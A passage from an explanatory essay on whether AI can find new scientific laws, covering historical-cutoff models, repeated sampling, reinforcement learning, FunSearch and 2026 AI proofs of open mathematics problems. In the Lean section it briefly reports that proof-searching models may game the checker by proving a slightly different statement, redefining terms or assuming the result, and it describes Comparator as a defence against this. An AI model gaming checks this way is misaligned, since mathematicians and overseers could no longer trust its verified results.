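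It switched to Newton's approach when Liu and colleagues let it see only the last two positions. Two points are not enough to fit an ellipse, but they are enough for a force calculation. If r(t) is the planet's position at time t, then over a short interval Δt,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the acceleration a(t), which comes from the force, bends it towards the sun. The network therefore had to compute something like the force to predict well, and the researchers could now recover it from the network with an R² of 0.999.

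So a transformer can represent Newton's force, and its design didn't cause the original failure. But the network given 100 positions predicted more accurately than the one given two, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. A developer who cared only about prediction would have chosen that network, the Keplerian one. The researchers limited the input to two positions because they knew that Newton's equations need no more, and they looked for the force because they already knew what it was. Liu and colleagues point out that the network doesn't output the law, and that a machine working alone would need some way to find it in its own internal numbers.

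A language model has an advantage over these networks on known physics, because its training text states Newton's law and explains how people found it. It might have little advantage on an unknown law, because a patchwork of general relativity and quantum mechanics could work as well for it as ellipses did for the orbit network.

### Models that have never read modern physics

It is hard to test with current knowledge whether a model can form a new concept, because no one can say in advance what the concept should be. Several groups have therefore trained models only on text from before a certain date. Researchers can then ask such a model for a later discovery and compare its answer with what scientists found.

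Michael Hla's project Machina Mirabilis trains a model on text from before 1900, which excludes quantum theory and relativity. *Mr. Chatterbox is a (weak) Victorian-era ethically trained model* (Willison, 2026) describes an even smaller model, which Trip Venturella trained on books from the British Library. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents Talkie, a larger model whose training text stops at the end of 1930. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM and describes Ranke-4B, a family of models from a team of economic historians. The table lists the models' sizes.

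| Model | Text ends | Parameters (billions) | Text collected (billions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.34 | 2.9 |
| GPT-1900 (Hla) | 1900 | 3.29 | 22 |
| GPT-1905 (Hla) | 1905 | 3.29 | about 40 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 | 54 |
| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946 | 4 | 80 |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 | 260 |

Hla's models come closest to a test of scientific discovery. *GPT-1905*, the published description of one of them, says the model's training text covers Max Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron, but not special relativity or the photon. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version that Hla trained further, first on old physics texts and then with reinforcement learning. The prompts present evidence that classical physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the model has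 to reason about why the physics it knows fails. This version scored 0.58 on Hla's test, and a later one did better.

That score is hard to interpret as a measure of discovery, because explaining why an old theory fails is much easier than finding its replacement. The prompts also contain strong hints, since physicists in 1900 had many unexplained observations and did not know which ones would overturn their theories. Reinforcement learning may add more hints, because the person or system scoring the attempts has to recognise a good explanation, and modern readers know which theories replaced the old ones. It also goes beyond training the model to predict human text.

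Levine and colleagues want to test whether Talkie can come up with inventions made after its cutoff, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter of 1935 or Alan Turing's theory of computing machines of 1936. So far they have published a simpler test, in which models trained on the same historical text had to write programs in Python, a language from the 1990s. The models saw a few example programs and had 100 attempts at each problem. They solved far fewer problems than models of the same design trained on the web, though larger models did somewhat better. Every correct answer was either a one-line program or a small change to one of the examples.

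In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet. Talkie wrote the decoding function, which required changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that it understands inverse operations. They may be right, but the idea of undoing a cipher was familiar long before 1930, and a test program still had to pick out the right answer from up to 100 answers.

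A model can also respond to an unfamiliar idea by fitting it into old ones. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a model of Classical Chinese that explained the internet in terms of manufacturing quotas under the Qing dynasty, and Bitcoin in terms of ritual jade. Its answers were grammatically flawless but entirely wrong. Nothing in the prompts described how the internet works, so the model could not have explained it correctly. But the example shows that fluent prose is weak evidence that a model has formed a new concept.

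### Old text is scarce and easily contaminated

Historical models are weak partly because not much old text is available in digital form. Today's models learn from trillions of tokens. Willison reports that the 28,035 books used to train Mr. Chatterbox contain only 2.93 billion tokens, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a collection of Polish text from before 1918, has 3.1 billion words. Almost all of TypewriterLM's text comes from library books. Only 0.13% of it, or 70 million tokens, comes from papers of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science.

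The text is also of poor quality, because older software makes many mistakes when it converts scanned pages into text. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, a model trained on such text learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on the same works transcribed by people. Simple automatic corrections raised this to 70%.

Unsurprisingly, these models know little science. Luo and colleagues tested them on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, most with four answer choices. Guessing would get about 25%. TypewriterLM got 27.9% and Talkie got 35.6%, while a modern model with only 4 billion parameters got 51.6%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because some questions use words or facts too recent for the older models.

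Later knowledge also gets into the text in many ways. Libraries record some books under the wrong date, and editors add introductions and footnotes to old works. Luo and colleagues removed ownership stamps, web addresses and publishers' details, and mention an earlier language model of 19th-century London that still produced "Digitized by Google". Levine and colleagues trained a program to detect words and phrases from after 1930 and discarded the documents it flagged. Talkie can nevertheless identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Hla acknowledges in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* that the standard GPT-1900 was trained on some later text, and describes a second version trained without it.

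Even a very good filter would miss a lot of modern text. If one token in 10,000 of TypewriterLM's collection were modern, that would be 5.4 million tokens, or about as much text as fifty of the books Mr. Chatterbox was trained on. A single popular book on Einstein would spoil a test on relativity.

Teaching a model to hold a conversation can leak in more modern information. Levine and colleagues wrote training dialogues from old etiquette manuals, encyclopaedias and cookbooks, but then used Claude, Anthropic's modern model, to judge Talkie's answers and to chat with it. They report that a smaller version answered in bulleted lists after this training. Luo and colleagues were stricter and allowed only answers whose words appeared in a passage from before 1913, apart from common function words such as "the". To check the cutoff, they measured how improbable short descriptions of 2,344 historical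 events were under their model. Events after 1913 were more improbable, whereas under a modern Llama model events from every period were about equally improbable. This shows that the filter worked on the whole, but not that every page on a particular subject is free of later information.

Telling a modern model to forget what it knows is no substitute for training one only on older text. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) reports that models reveal less later knowledge when the prompt forbids them to use it than when the prompt merely asks them to imagine an earlier date. The effect of the wording shows that the knowledge is still in the model and can shape an answer unnoticed. Researchers must currently choose between a model that may use later knowledge and one that knows much less. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, Google's Gemini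 3.7 Flash scored 98.2 on questions of knowledge, while the two versions of Talkie scored 20.3 and 22.6.

### Could a model from 1911 find general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed the most ambitious test of this kind, which is to train an AI system on human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He described the test in an interview in Bangalore on 17 February 2026, according to Zaruko's *The Einstein Test*. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that Hassabis would count success as proof of artificial general intelligence.

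General relativity is a good choice because so much of the material already existed in 1911. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905 and had since argued that gravity bends light. Bernhard Riemann had worked out the geometry of curved spaces in the 1850s, and Italian mathematicians had developed the methods for calculating with it. Astronomers also knew that Mercury's orbit turns about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's law predicts, which gave them a number to test a new theory against.

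A model would have had to connect Riemann's geometry with gravity, much as Swanson linked two literatures. It would also have needed an idea that no text stated, that matter curves space and time and that planets follow the straightest available paths through them. Einstein himself took several more years to work this out. A mathematician friend pointed him to the geometry, and in 1913 he published a set of equations that he later abandoned.

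None of today's historical models could give a meaningful result. A model that barely beats guessing on school science would fail the test even if prediction can, in principle, lead to new laws. Existing collections of historical text are also mostly in English, while much of the work Einstein relied on was in German, French or Italian. A fair test needs a control, which could be a modern model of the same size trained on the same amount of text, including some that explains general relativity. If the control can't derive the theory's consequences, we can't conclude anything about discovery from the historical model's failure.

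Better models may be possible, since Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. There would be less text from before 1912, and the original ChatGPT was far from able to derive new physics. If a much more capable model passed the control but still failed, that would be evidence against the idea that models can learn new laws from text.

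Success would be much more informative, provided that nobody could trace it to a leak. The correct equations, with a derivation from ideas of 1911 and the right figure for Mercury, would be hard to explain as luck. Success would mean less if the prompt mentioned curved space, because that would supply the central idea. It would also mean less if researchers generated a thousand answers and published the one that resembled Einstein's, because they would be using their own knowledge of the theory to choose it, which nobody could do for quantum gravity.

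Like Altman's quantum gravity test, Hassabis's proposal doesn't limit how the system works at runtime. The system could spend months writing down equations, comparing them with Mercury's orbit and starting again, much as Einstein did. A system that passed this way would have made the discovery, but by searching at runtime.

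## What do written reasoning, self-criticism and repeated querying add?

The same trained network could write out general relativity directly or find it after months of trial and error, depending on how its developers used it. They can let it write out its reasoning, run it thousands of times, have it criticise its own drafts, or train it further on its best attempts. These methods add different things, although people often describe them all as giving the model more time to think.

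Written reasoning gives a model more computing steps, because each token adds a forward pass that can build on the results so far. Kurtulush cites an early experiment in which a 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of school arithmetic problems after learning to write the steps, and 5.2% after learning to write only the answer. Another study that Kurtulush cites found that 95% of the gain from written reasoning on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the response. So the extra steps mostly help a model calculate, but don't show which of its lines are wrong.

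### Trying many times

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Its chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.0001, the chance of at least one success is about 63% after 10,000 attempts and 95% after 30,000. If p is zero, the chance remains zero however many attempts are made.

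*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one of a model's repeated attempts solved. The models are long out of date, but the pattern is still useful. The table compares the measured coverage with what the formula would give if every problem in a test were equally hard.

| Model and test | Covered by one attempt | Attempts | Formula, if equally hard | Measured |
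|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, real software faults (SWE-bench Lite) | 15.9% | 250 | nearly 100% | 56% |
| Gemma-2B, programming contests (CodeContests) | 0.02% | 10,000 | 86% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-160M, competition mathematics (MATH) | 0.27% | 10,000 | nearly 100% | 57% |

The gains are large but far smaller than the formula predicts, because the problems differ in difficulty. A first-try score of 0.02% probably comes from a few problems that the model solves occasionally and many that it almost never solves. According to *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), if the values of p were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts would be 1/(k + 1). With more very hard problems, the unsolved share falls more slowly, in proportion to k^(−α). For α = 0.3, making ten times as many attempts only halves the unsolved share.

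We can't predict from a curve of problems solved against number of attempts whether a model will solve one particular open problem. Models of the Pythia family solved none of the programming contest problems in 10,000 attempts at each. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that n attempts per problem don't determine the success rate for more than n attempts, however many problems the test contains. After 10,000 failures on a single problem, the chance of success per attempt could be zero, or it could be 1 in 5,000, which would produce such a run 14% of the time.

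Coverage is useful only if something can pick out the right attempt. A test suite can do this for software, and a proof assistant can do it for formal proofs. For mathematics problems in ordinary language, Brown and colleagues tried majority voting and models trained to score answers. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the coverage of Llama-3-8B on MATH from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the accuracy of the best selection method rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. For more than half of the problems, the model produced a right answer that this method failed to select.

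Some of those right answers were luck. Competition problems often have small whole numbers as answers, so thousands of attempts will hit some by accident, which may explain much of the 57% for the tiny Pythia model. But *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a base model, one without reinforcement learning, can also reach rare right answers by sound reasoning. The researchers checked by hand the reasoning behind its right answers to 25 school arithmetic questions, each of which it got right in fewer than 5% of its attempts. For 24 of them, at least one attempt had reached the answer by sound reasoning.

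A checker that makes mistakes also limits what sampling can achieve, as Stroebl and colleagues showed in work that *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) cites. If a model is right once in 10,000 attempts, and its checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones, the checker will accept about 100 wrong answers for each right one. An accepted answer is then right about 1% of the time, however many attempts the model makes. For theories of quantum gravity, the checker would at first be a physicist, who would need about 27 years to read 10,000 papers at one a day and would surely accept some bad ones.

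### Checking each step

Checking an answer in parts can mean far fewer attempts. If a derivation has 40 steps and the model gets each step right half the time, a whole attempt succeeds with probability 1/2⁴⁰, so the model needs about 1.1 × 10¹² attempts on average. If a checker instead examines each step as soon as it is written, and the model rewrites the step until it passes, each step takes two tries on average and the whole derivation takes about 80 single-step tries.

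| Chance that a step is right | Whole attempts needed (40 steps each) | Single steps needed with checking |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1 trillion | 80 |
| 90% | 68 | 44 |
| 99% | 1.5 | 40 |

The middle column also shows how much the chance of success depends on the reliability of each step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses the term "multiplicative barrier" for the exponential fall in that chance as a chain of reasoning gets longer. A model whose success rate per step rises from 50% to 90% goes from hopeless to fairly practical, even without a checker.

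The checker must rarely accept a wrong step, though. If it accepts 5% of wrong steps in the 50% case, about 95.2% of accepted steps are right, and only 14% of finished derivations contain no error.

A harder condition is that a right step must be recognisable when it appears. A proof assistant can confirm that a step follows from the ones before, but a step can be valid but useless, like 4 + 9 = 13 in the Game of 24. The solver needs an estimate of whether the position after the step is worth continuing from.

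Tree search over text uses such estimates, and some versions can return to an earlier position if everything later looks bad. In Yao and colleagues' *Tree of Thoughts*, searching with the model's own ratings of the remaining numbers raised its success on a three-step arithmetic puzzle from 4% to 74%. The ratings were rough, but they didn't have to be right very often in such a short puzzle, and arithmetic settled whether the final answer was correct.

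In such a system, the language model mainly proposes steps to try, much as AlphaGo Zero's network supplied the probabilities its search used to choose which moves to try first. Random strings of tokens would almost never contain a sensible step. A model that has learned from the literature proposes a handful of steps that a trained person might try, which makes the search computationally feasible.

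Many people find that words come to mind in a plausible order, and that they reject most of them after thinking more critically. A model that writes its answer directly can't delete what it has written, so by the time a flaw in its argument shows, the flaw is already part of the input for everything that follows.

### Do errors have to compound?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has used this point to argue that models that write one token at a time can't be relied on for long answers. Suppose each token has a probability e of making an acceptable answer impossible, whatever tokens follow. The probability that n tokens all avoid this is (1 − e)ⁿ. For a paper of 50,000 tokens and an e of one in 10,000, that is 0.7%.

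He and those who agree with him add that mistakes should make further mistakes more likely. For example, a model commenting on a chess game might write that Black has lost the queen when the queen is still on the board. Chess books rarely contain such errors, so the model must continue a kind of text it has rarely seen, and it tends to treat the error as fact.

The usual reply is that a model can often recover from a mistake. People drafting essays notice and fix many of their mistakes, and a model can also write "wait, that is wrong" and correct itself. In LeCun's formula, e should then include only the mistakes that the model doesn't correct. If the model in the example repaired 99% of its errors, e would fall to one in a million and the chance of a sound paper would rise from 0.7% to 95%. Reinforcement learning also weakens the second part of his argument, because it trains a model on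 its own text, including its mistakes.

So LeCun's arithmetic is correct, but it settles nothing until we know how well models find their own errors.

### Can a model find its own mistakes?

The early evidence on self-criticism was discouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues had models answer questions, review their answers and answer again. Some earlier experiments had reported gains from this, but they had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. Without the correct answers as a guide, the models' revised answers were mostly worse than their first ones.

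A review can easily lower a model's accuracy when most of its first answers are right. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, d the chance that the review spoils a right answer, and u the chance that it repairs a wrong one. The review raises accuracy only if (1 − a)u is greater than ad, so the higher a is, the larger u must be relative to d. A model that starts at 80% must be more than four times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

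Song and colleagues studied the critic separately in *Mind the Gap* (2024). They had a model generate many answers to a question and score them, then measured the generation-verification gap, which is how much better its highly rated answers were than its average answer. The gap tended to grow with the amount of computing used to train the model, but it depended on the task. It was small on questions of fact, presumably because recognising the right birthplace draws on the same memory as naming it. In factorising, by contrast, checking an answer is easier than finding one, because it takes only one multiplication.

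In physics, checking an answer is sometimes easier than finding it, but not always. Checking that a set of equations reduces to Einstein's at large scales is usually easier than coming up with the equations. But a model asked whether space is really made of loops has little basis for judging its answer except the opinions in its training text.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It wrote long passages of reasoning in which it went back over its work and changed course, and it seemed to have learned to do this during that training. Yue and colleagues later found reflective passages in the correct solutions that base models, which have not had reinforcement learning, gave to the hardest problems of the 2024 AIME competition. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*,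 suggest that such patterns are already present from earlier training and that reinforcement learning makes them frequent because they lead to reward.

More checking need not make a model better at detecting errors. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a one-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of reinforcement learning on school arithmetic. They planted mistakes in worked solutions and trained simple programs to detect them from the network's internal numbers. Given one flawed and one sound example, the best of these programs would rank them correctly about 84% of the time and the worst about 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures hardly changed during training. The network carried a useful signal about errors from the start, and reinforcement learning didn't improve it. The study covers a single small model whose accuracy rose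 by only three points, so it is weak evidence about systems that have had far more of this training.

### Learning from selected attempts

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems moves the selection from runtime into training. For each problem the model writes a group of attempts, often eight, and a checker gives each a reward r of 1 or 0. The training program then computes an advantage for each attempt,

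A = (r − mean)/(standard deviation),

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. If two of eight attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt gets A = 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. An update then makes the tokens of the right attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to A.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every A is zero. The model therefore learns nothing from problems beyond its ability, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. To address this, they had a teacher write solutions to 20 problems near the limit of what the model could do, trained the model on these solutions, and continued with reinforcement learning. After three rounds, coverage at 256 attempts was on average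 9.8 percentage points above the base models', whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

Yue and colleagues had concluded from results like that −0.5 that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give good answers that its base model could already give, and loses some rare ones in the process. In their tests, models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when each had one attempt, but the base models overtook them when each had dozens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts than its trained version did. The base models could also already produce the solutions that the trained models wrote.

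Training can raise a model's average first-try score while lowering its chance of solving some problems given many attempts. Suppose it raises the chance that a single attempt succeeds from 10% to 50% on one problem and lowers it from 1% to 0.001% on another. The average first-try score rises from 5.5% to 25%, but the chance of solving the second problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from 92% to 0.3%.

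### Sharpening or new ability?

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accept the losses but think they hide real gains. Most of the training goes into problems that the model already solves once in eight attempts. The model is almost certain to solve such a problem within 256 attempts, so further training on it can't extend coverage and can only narrow the range of answers. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training problems, first-try accuracy on two harder mathematics tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage at 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

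Chen and colleagues tracked the problems that the base model had failed 256 times. Ordinary training made some of them solvable, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. They then trained a model only on problems it had never solved. Their method gives each failure a reward of −1 without comparing it with the group, which makes failed attempts less likely and leaves more probability for other attempts. This raised coverage above the base model's on the harder tests. A refined version reached 63.3% on the 2025 AIME, up from 53.3%, a gain of only three problems out of 30.

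How much this proves depends on what "couldn't solve" means. A model with a probability p = 0.2% of solving a problem on each attempt fails 256 times in a row in 60% of cases, so a problem that looks newly solvable may already have been solvable. *ProRL* reports that very long reinforcement learning finds strategies that the base model doesn't find even with extensive sampling, but the same difficulty applies to that claim. No finite number of failures shows that p was zero, and p is never exactly zero for a transformer that samples at random.

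Experiments with invented tasks avoid some of this, because the researchers know what the model has seen. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model a set of made-up operations on strings of letters. After reinforcement learning on pairs of these operations, the model could apply them one after another in new pairs and in longer chains than any it had trained on. Training it to predict the same data as text did not teach it either skill, and neither did reinforcement learning on single operations.

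Others have found similar effects in mathematics. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training a 4-billion-parameter model on joined pairs of problems raised its accuracy on joined triples from 40% to 69%. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a puzzle like the Game of 24, but with any target and a varying number of inputs. Their models learned to solve puzzles with more inputs than they had trained on, and to build expressions of shapes they hadn't practised. Expressions that split into two equal halves were easier for the models than long one-sided chains, in which each result feeds the next.

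So models can learn to combine familiar operations in ways they haven't seen, but the evidence that they can come up with a new kind of operation is poor. *OMEGA* (2025) tested models on mathematics problems that needed a different strategy from those in training, and accuracy stayed near zero in most cases.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues show this failure clearly. They invented a form of arithmetic with scrambled number names and two kinds of problem: finding the result of a series of operations, which is best done by working forwards, and finding the starting number, which is best done by working backwards. Before reinforcement learning, some models were trained only on forward solutions, some only on backward solutions and some on a random mixture. On harder problems, the forward-only models levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only models at about 50%. The models trained on both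 reached at least 95%, because they learned which method fitted which problem. No model in these experiments developed a method it hadn't been shown, although each method is the other in reverse.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) offers a way to reconcile the two camps. The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on problems with 2 to 10 operations. On problems of that length, where the models had little left to gain, reinforcement learning never increased the share they solved at least once in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve occasionally, did increase that share, even for problems with up to 20. But when the researchers changed the setting of the problems, reinforcement learning helped only if at least about 1% of the original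 training text had used the new setting. With 0.1% or none, it failed.

The 40-step derivation makes the dispute look even smaller. If reinforcement learning raises the reliability of each step from 50% to 90%, the derivation takes about 68 attempts instead of about a trillion. Anyone watching would call that a new ability, though a critic can fairly say that training only sharpened steps the model already knew. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues that this is how reinforcement learning produces its apparent leaps. It might bring a theory of quantum gravity within reach if the theory needs only a very long chain of known moves, but if it needs a move no physicist has made, the model would be in the same position as the forward-only models.

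### Evolving programs

An outer loop can build on its own successes without changing the model. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in December 2023, does this with computer programs. People first write a program with one function missing and a second program that scores the first one's output. FunSearch then puts two of the better versions of the function so far into a prompt, ordered by score, and has a language model write the next version. It runs that version, discards it if it crashes, otherwise stores it with its score, and repeats the process. The stored programs are kept in separate groups. FunSearch periodically empties the weakest groups and restarts them with good programs from the others, so that a single early success doesn't take over every group.

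FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets, which are sets of points in a grid with no three in a line. The eight-dimensional grid has three positions along each dimension, so it contains 3⁸ = 6,561 points. The largest known cap set in this grid had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512. Any two points determine the third on their line, so a computer only has to check 130,816 pairs to confirm that the set is valid. AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's 2025 successor to FunSearch, runs the same kind of loop with stronger models and rewrites whole programs instead of one function.

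FunSearch's model was trained to continue text and code, and most of what it wrote was no improvement. Scoring its programs led to better ones by changing what the model had to continue. After enough rounds, the prompt contained two programs better than any person had written, and a plausible continuation was a third that might be better still. A title page could not have set up such a prompt, because nobody could have written the prompt's contents in advance.

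The loop also depends on scores that rise gradually. A set of 500 points scores higher than one of 490, so the score shows progress before the problem is solved. If the scoring program had returned only "solved" or "not solved", FunSearch would have been doing plain repeated sampling.

### Which of these add new information?

*DecompRL* (2026) describes a measure of information that applies to all these methods. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, picking out a success supplies −log₂ p bits. Using a perfect checker to find the one success among 10,000 complete papers therefore supplies 13.3 bits, slightly less than the 15 or so needed to specify a single token from a vocabulary of 30,000.

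The 40-step derivation needs 40 bits of information, whether the checker tests whole attempts or single steps. If it tests only whole attempts, almost every verdict is a predictable "no" that carries very little information, so it takes a trillion verdicts to provide 40 bits. If it tests single steps, "yes" and "no" are equally likely each time, and 80 verdicts are enough.

Written reasoning and self-criticism use only the prompt, the weights and the random numbers from sampling, so they can't add a fact about the world that these don't already contain in some form. Repeated sampling adds only more random numbers, which carry no information about the problem until something selects among the results. All three can still lead to statements that no text contains, because a text can determine the answer to a question without stating it, just as a number determines its factors. Much of mathematics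 similarly consists of deriving theorems that the axioms already determine.

A proof assistant adds no facts about the world, since its verdicts follow from rules that the model has probably read. But it applies those rules reliably over a long proof and the model doesn't, so in practice its verdicts give the model new information. Reinforcement learning uses these verdicts to adjust the model's weights, which can help with later problems that have no checker. Training on a teacher's solutions adds knowledge from the teacher. Only an experiment or an observation can decide between two theories that agree with everything written so far.

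The number of bits a checker must supply to reach a theory of quantum gravity depends on how likely the model already is to write it. In the invented example of the title page, a perfect predictor wrote the true theory about once in 2,400 attempts, so the checker would need to supply only about 11 bits. If the theory instead rests on a hundred ideas, each of which the model would propose one time in a thousand, the gap is about 1,000 bits, and no feasible number of complete attempts could close it. Physicists would have to tell the good ideas from the bad ones long before they had a finished theory to test.

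## Which open problems have systems with runtime search solved?

In 2026, AI systems produced proofs for hundreds of open problems in mathematics, including two of the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. As far as their developers have described them, all of these systems searched at runtime, some on an enormous scale. Mathematics suits this kind of search because a computer can check a finished proof, but nobody has such a test for a theory of quantum gravity.

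### What Lean checks

The usual checker is Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Every step of a Lean proof must follow from earlier steps by fixed rules, and a small program called the kernel rejects the proof if any step doesn't. New proofs can build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that people have already entered.

A model that searches for anything Lean will accept may cheat by proving a slightly different statement, redefining a term to make the statement trivial, or adding the result as an assumption. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a program called Comparator that blocks these tricks. It keeps a trusted copy of the statement, requires the submitted proof to prove exactly that statement, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecks the whole proof with Lean's kernel.

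People still have to check that the trusted statement means what mathematicians intended. Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to open problems, but the model had found them in existing literature. Weil deleted the post, and Hassabis called the episode embarrassing (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

### Erdős problems on a fixed budget

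Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed those problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom lists 1,217 of them on a website, and 652 were still open in August 2026. That May, an OpenAI model disproved one of Erdős's most famous conjectures, about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, OpenAI described it as a general reasoning model not designed to search through proof strategies. If so, any trial and error would have taken place in the model's written reasoning.

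Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the proof was 18 pages long but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. The 18-page proof cites a deep theorem that Mathlib didn't contain, so the Lean version had to prove that theorem too.

In August OpenAI published ten more results from an early version of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the token cost of finding all ten solutions at about $2,000. That figure may exclude attempts on problems the model failed to solve. Scientific American reports that one of the results, on a question about infinite groups, built on two recent papers by mathematicians, which OpenAI's first press release did not mention.

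The mathematician Terence Tao has complained that evidence like this is hard to interpret because companies announce successes and not failures, and often don't disclose how many attempts they made or how much people helped. To address this, Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, set up a controlled test with Bloom, who chose 68 open problems that he considered especially interesting and difficult. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours and no human help. It could use Lean, mathematical software and an offline collection of 476,000 papers, and it could keep revising its proof until Comparator accepted it or the budget ran out.

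GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and various set-ups, and it solved three more. All the attempts cost over $220,000 in total. In the table, a network is a set of points with links between some of them, and a colouring must give linked points different colours.

| Problem | Answer | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
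|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If all subsets of n whole numbers have different sums, must the largest number be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ? | No | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74. Can a network be as close as we like to needing only two colours, and still need infinitely many? | No | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126. Add every pair in a set of n numbers. Must the number of primes that divide these sums grow faster than log n? | Yes | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
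| 548. Must a network of n points with at least (k − 1)n/2 + 1 links contain every tree (a connected network without loops) that has k links? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571. For every fraction α from 1 up to 2, is there a two-colourable pattern that a network of n points can avoid only while it has at most about nᵅ links? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Epoch AI priced Astra's tokens too low during the main run, so the failed attempts cost about $550 each. It corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost less than $300 at the right prices.

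Bloom's first impression is that the six solutions to problem 74 use three different arguments, as do the four solutions to problem 126. If he is right, the model was not simply writing out one proof stored in its weights.

The failures are less informative. Astra made 172 attempts at 56 of the unsolved problems, or about three per problem. If it could solve a problem in a third of its attempts, it would still fail three times in a row 30% of the time. Some attempts may also have failed because writing a proof in Lean can be much harder than finding the argument.

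### Navier–Stokes and ten thousand agents

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. For about 90 years, mathematicians had asked whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time, even though viscosity tends to smooth out the motion. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) proves that it can. In the proof, a smooth outside force sets a still fluid moving, and the fluid forms a whirlpool that spirals inwards, stretches and speeds up while its total energy stays finite.

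Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credits Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa with much of the groundwork. They had stacked infinitely many well-behaved solutions in layers so that the combined flow broke down. But the force needed to drive that flow was not smooth, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. The AI system had to remove this obstacle.

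OpenAI used an unreleased model, which it describes as far more capable than GPT-6 Astra. It ran many copies of the model as agents that could run code, read stored web pages and send each other messages. Researchers asked some groups of agents to prove that flows always stay smooth and other groups to prove that flows can break down. About 100 agents first solved an easier version of the problem, without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution as a starting point.

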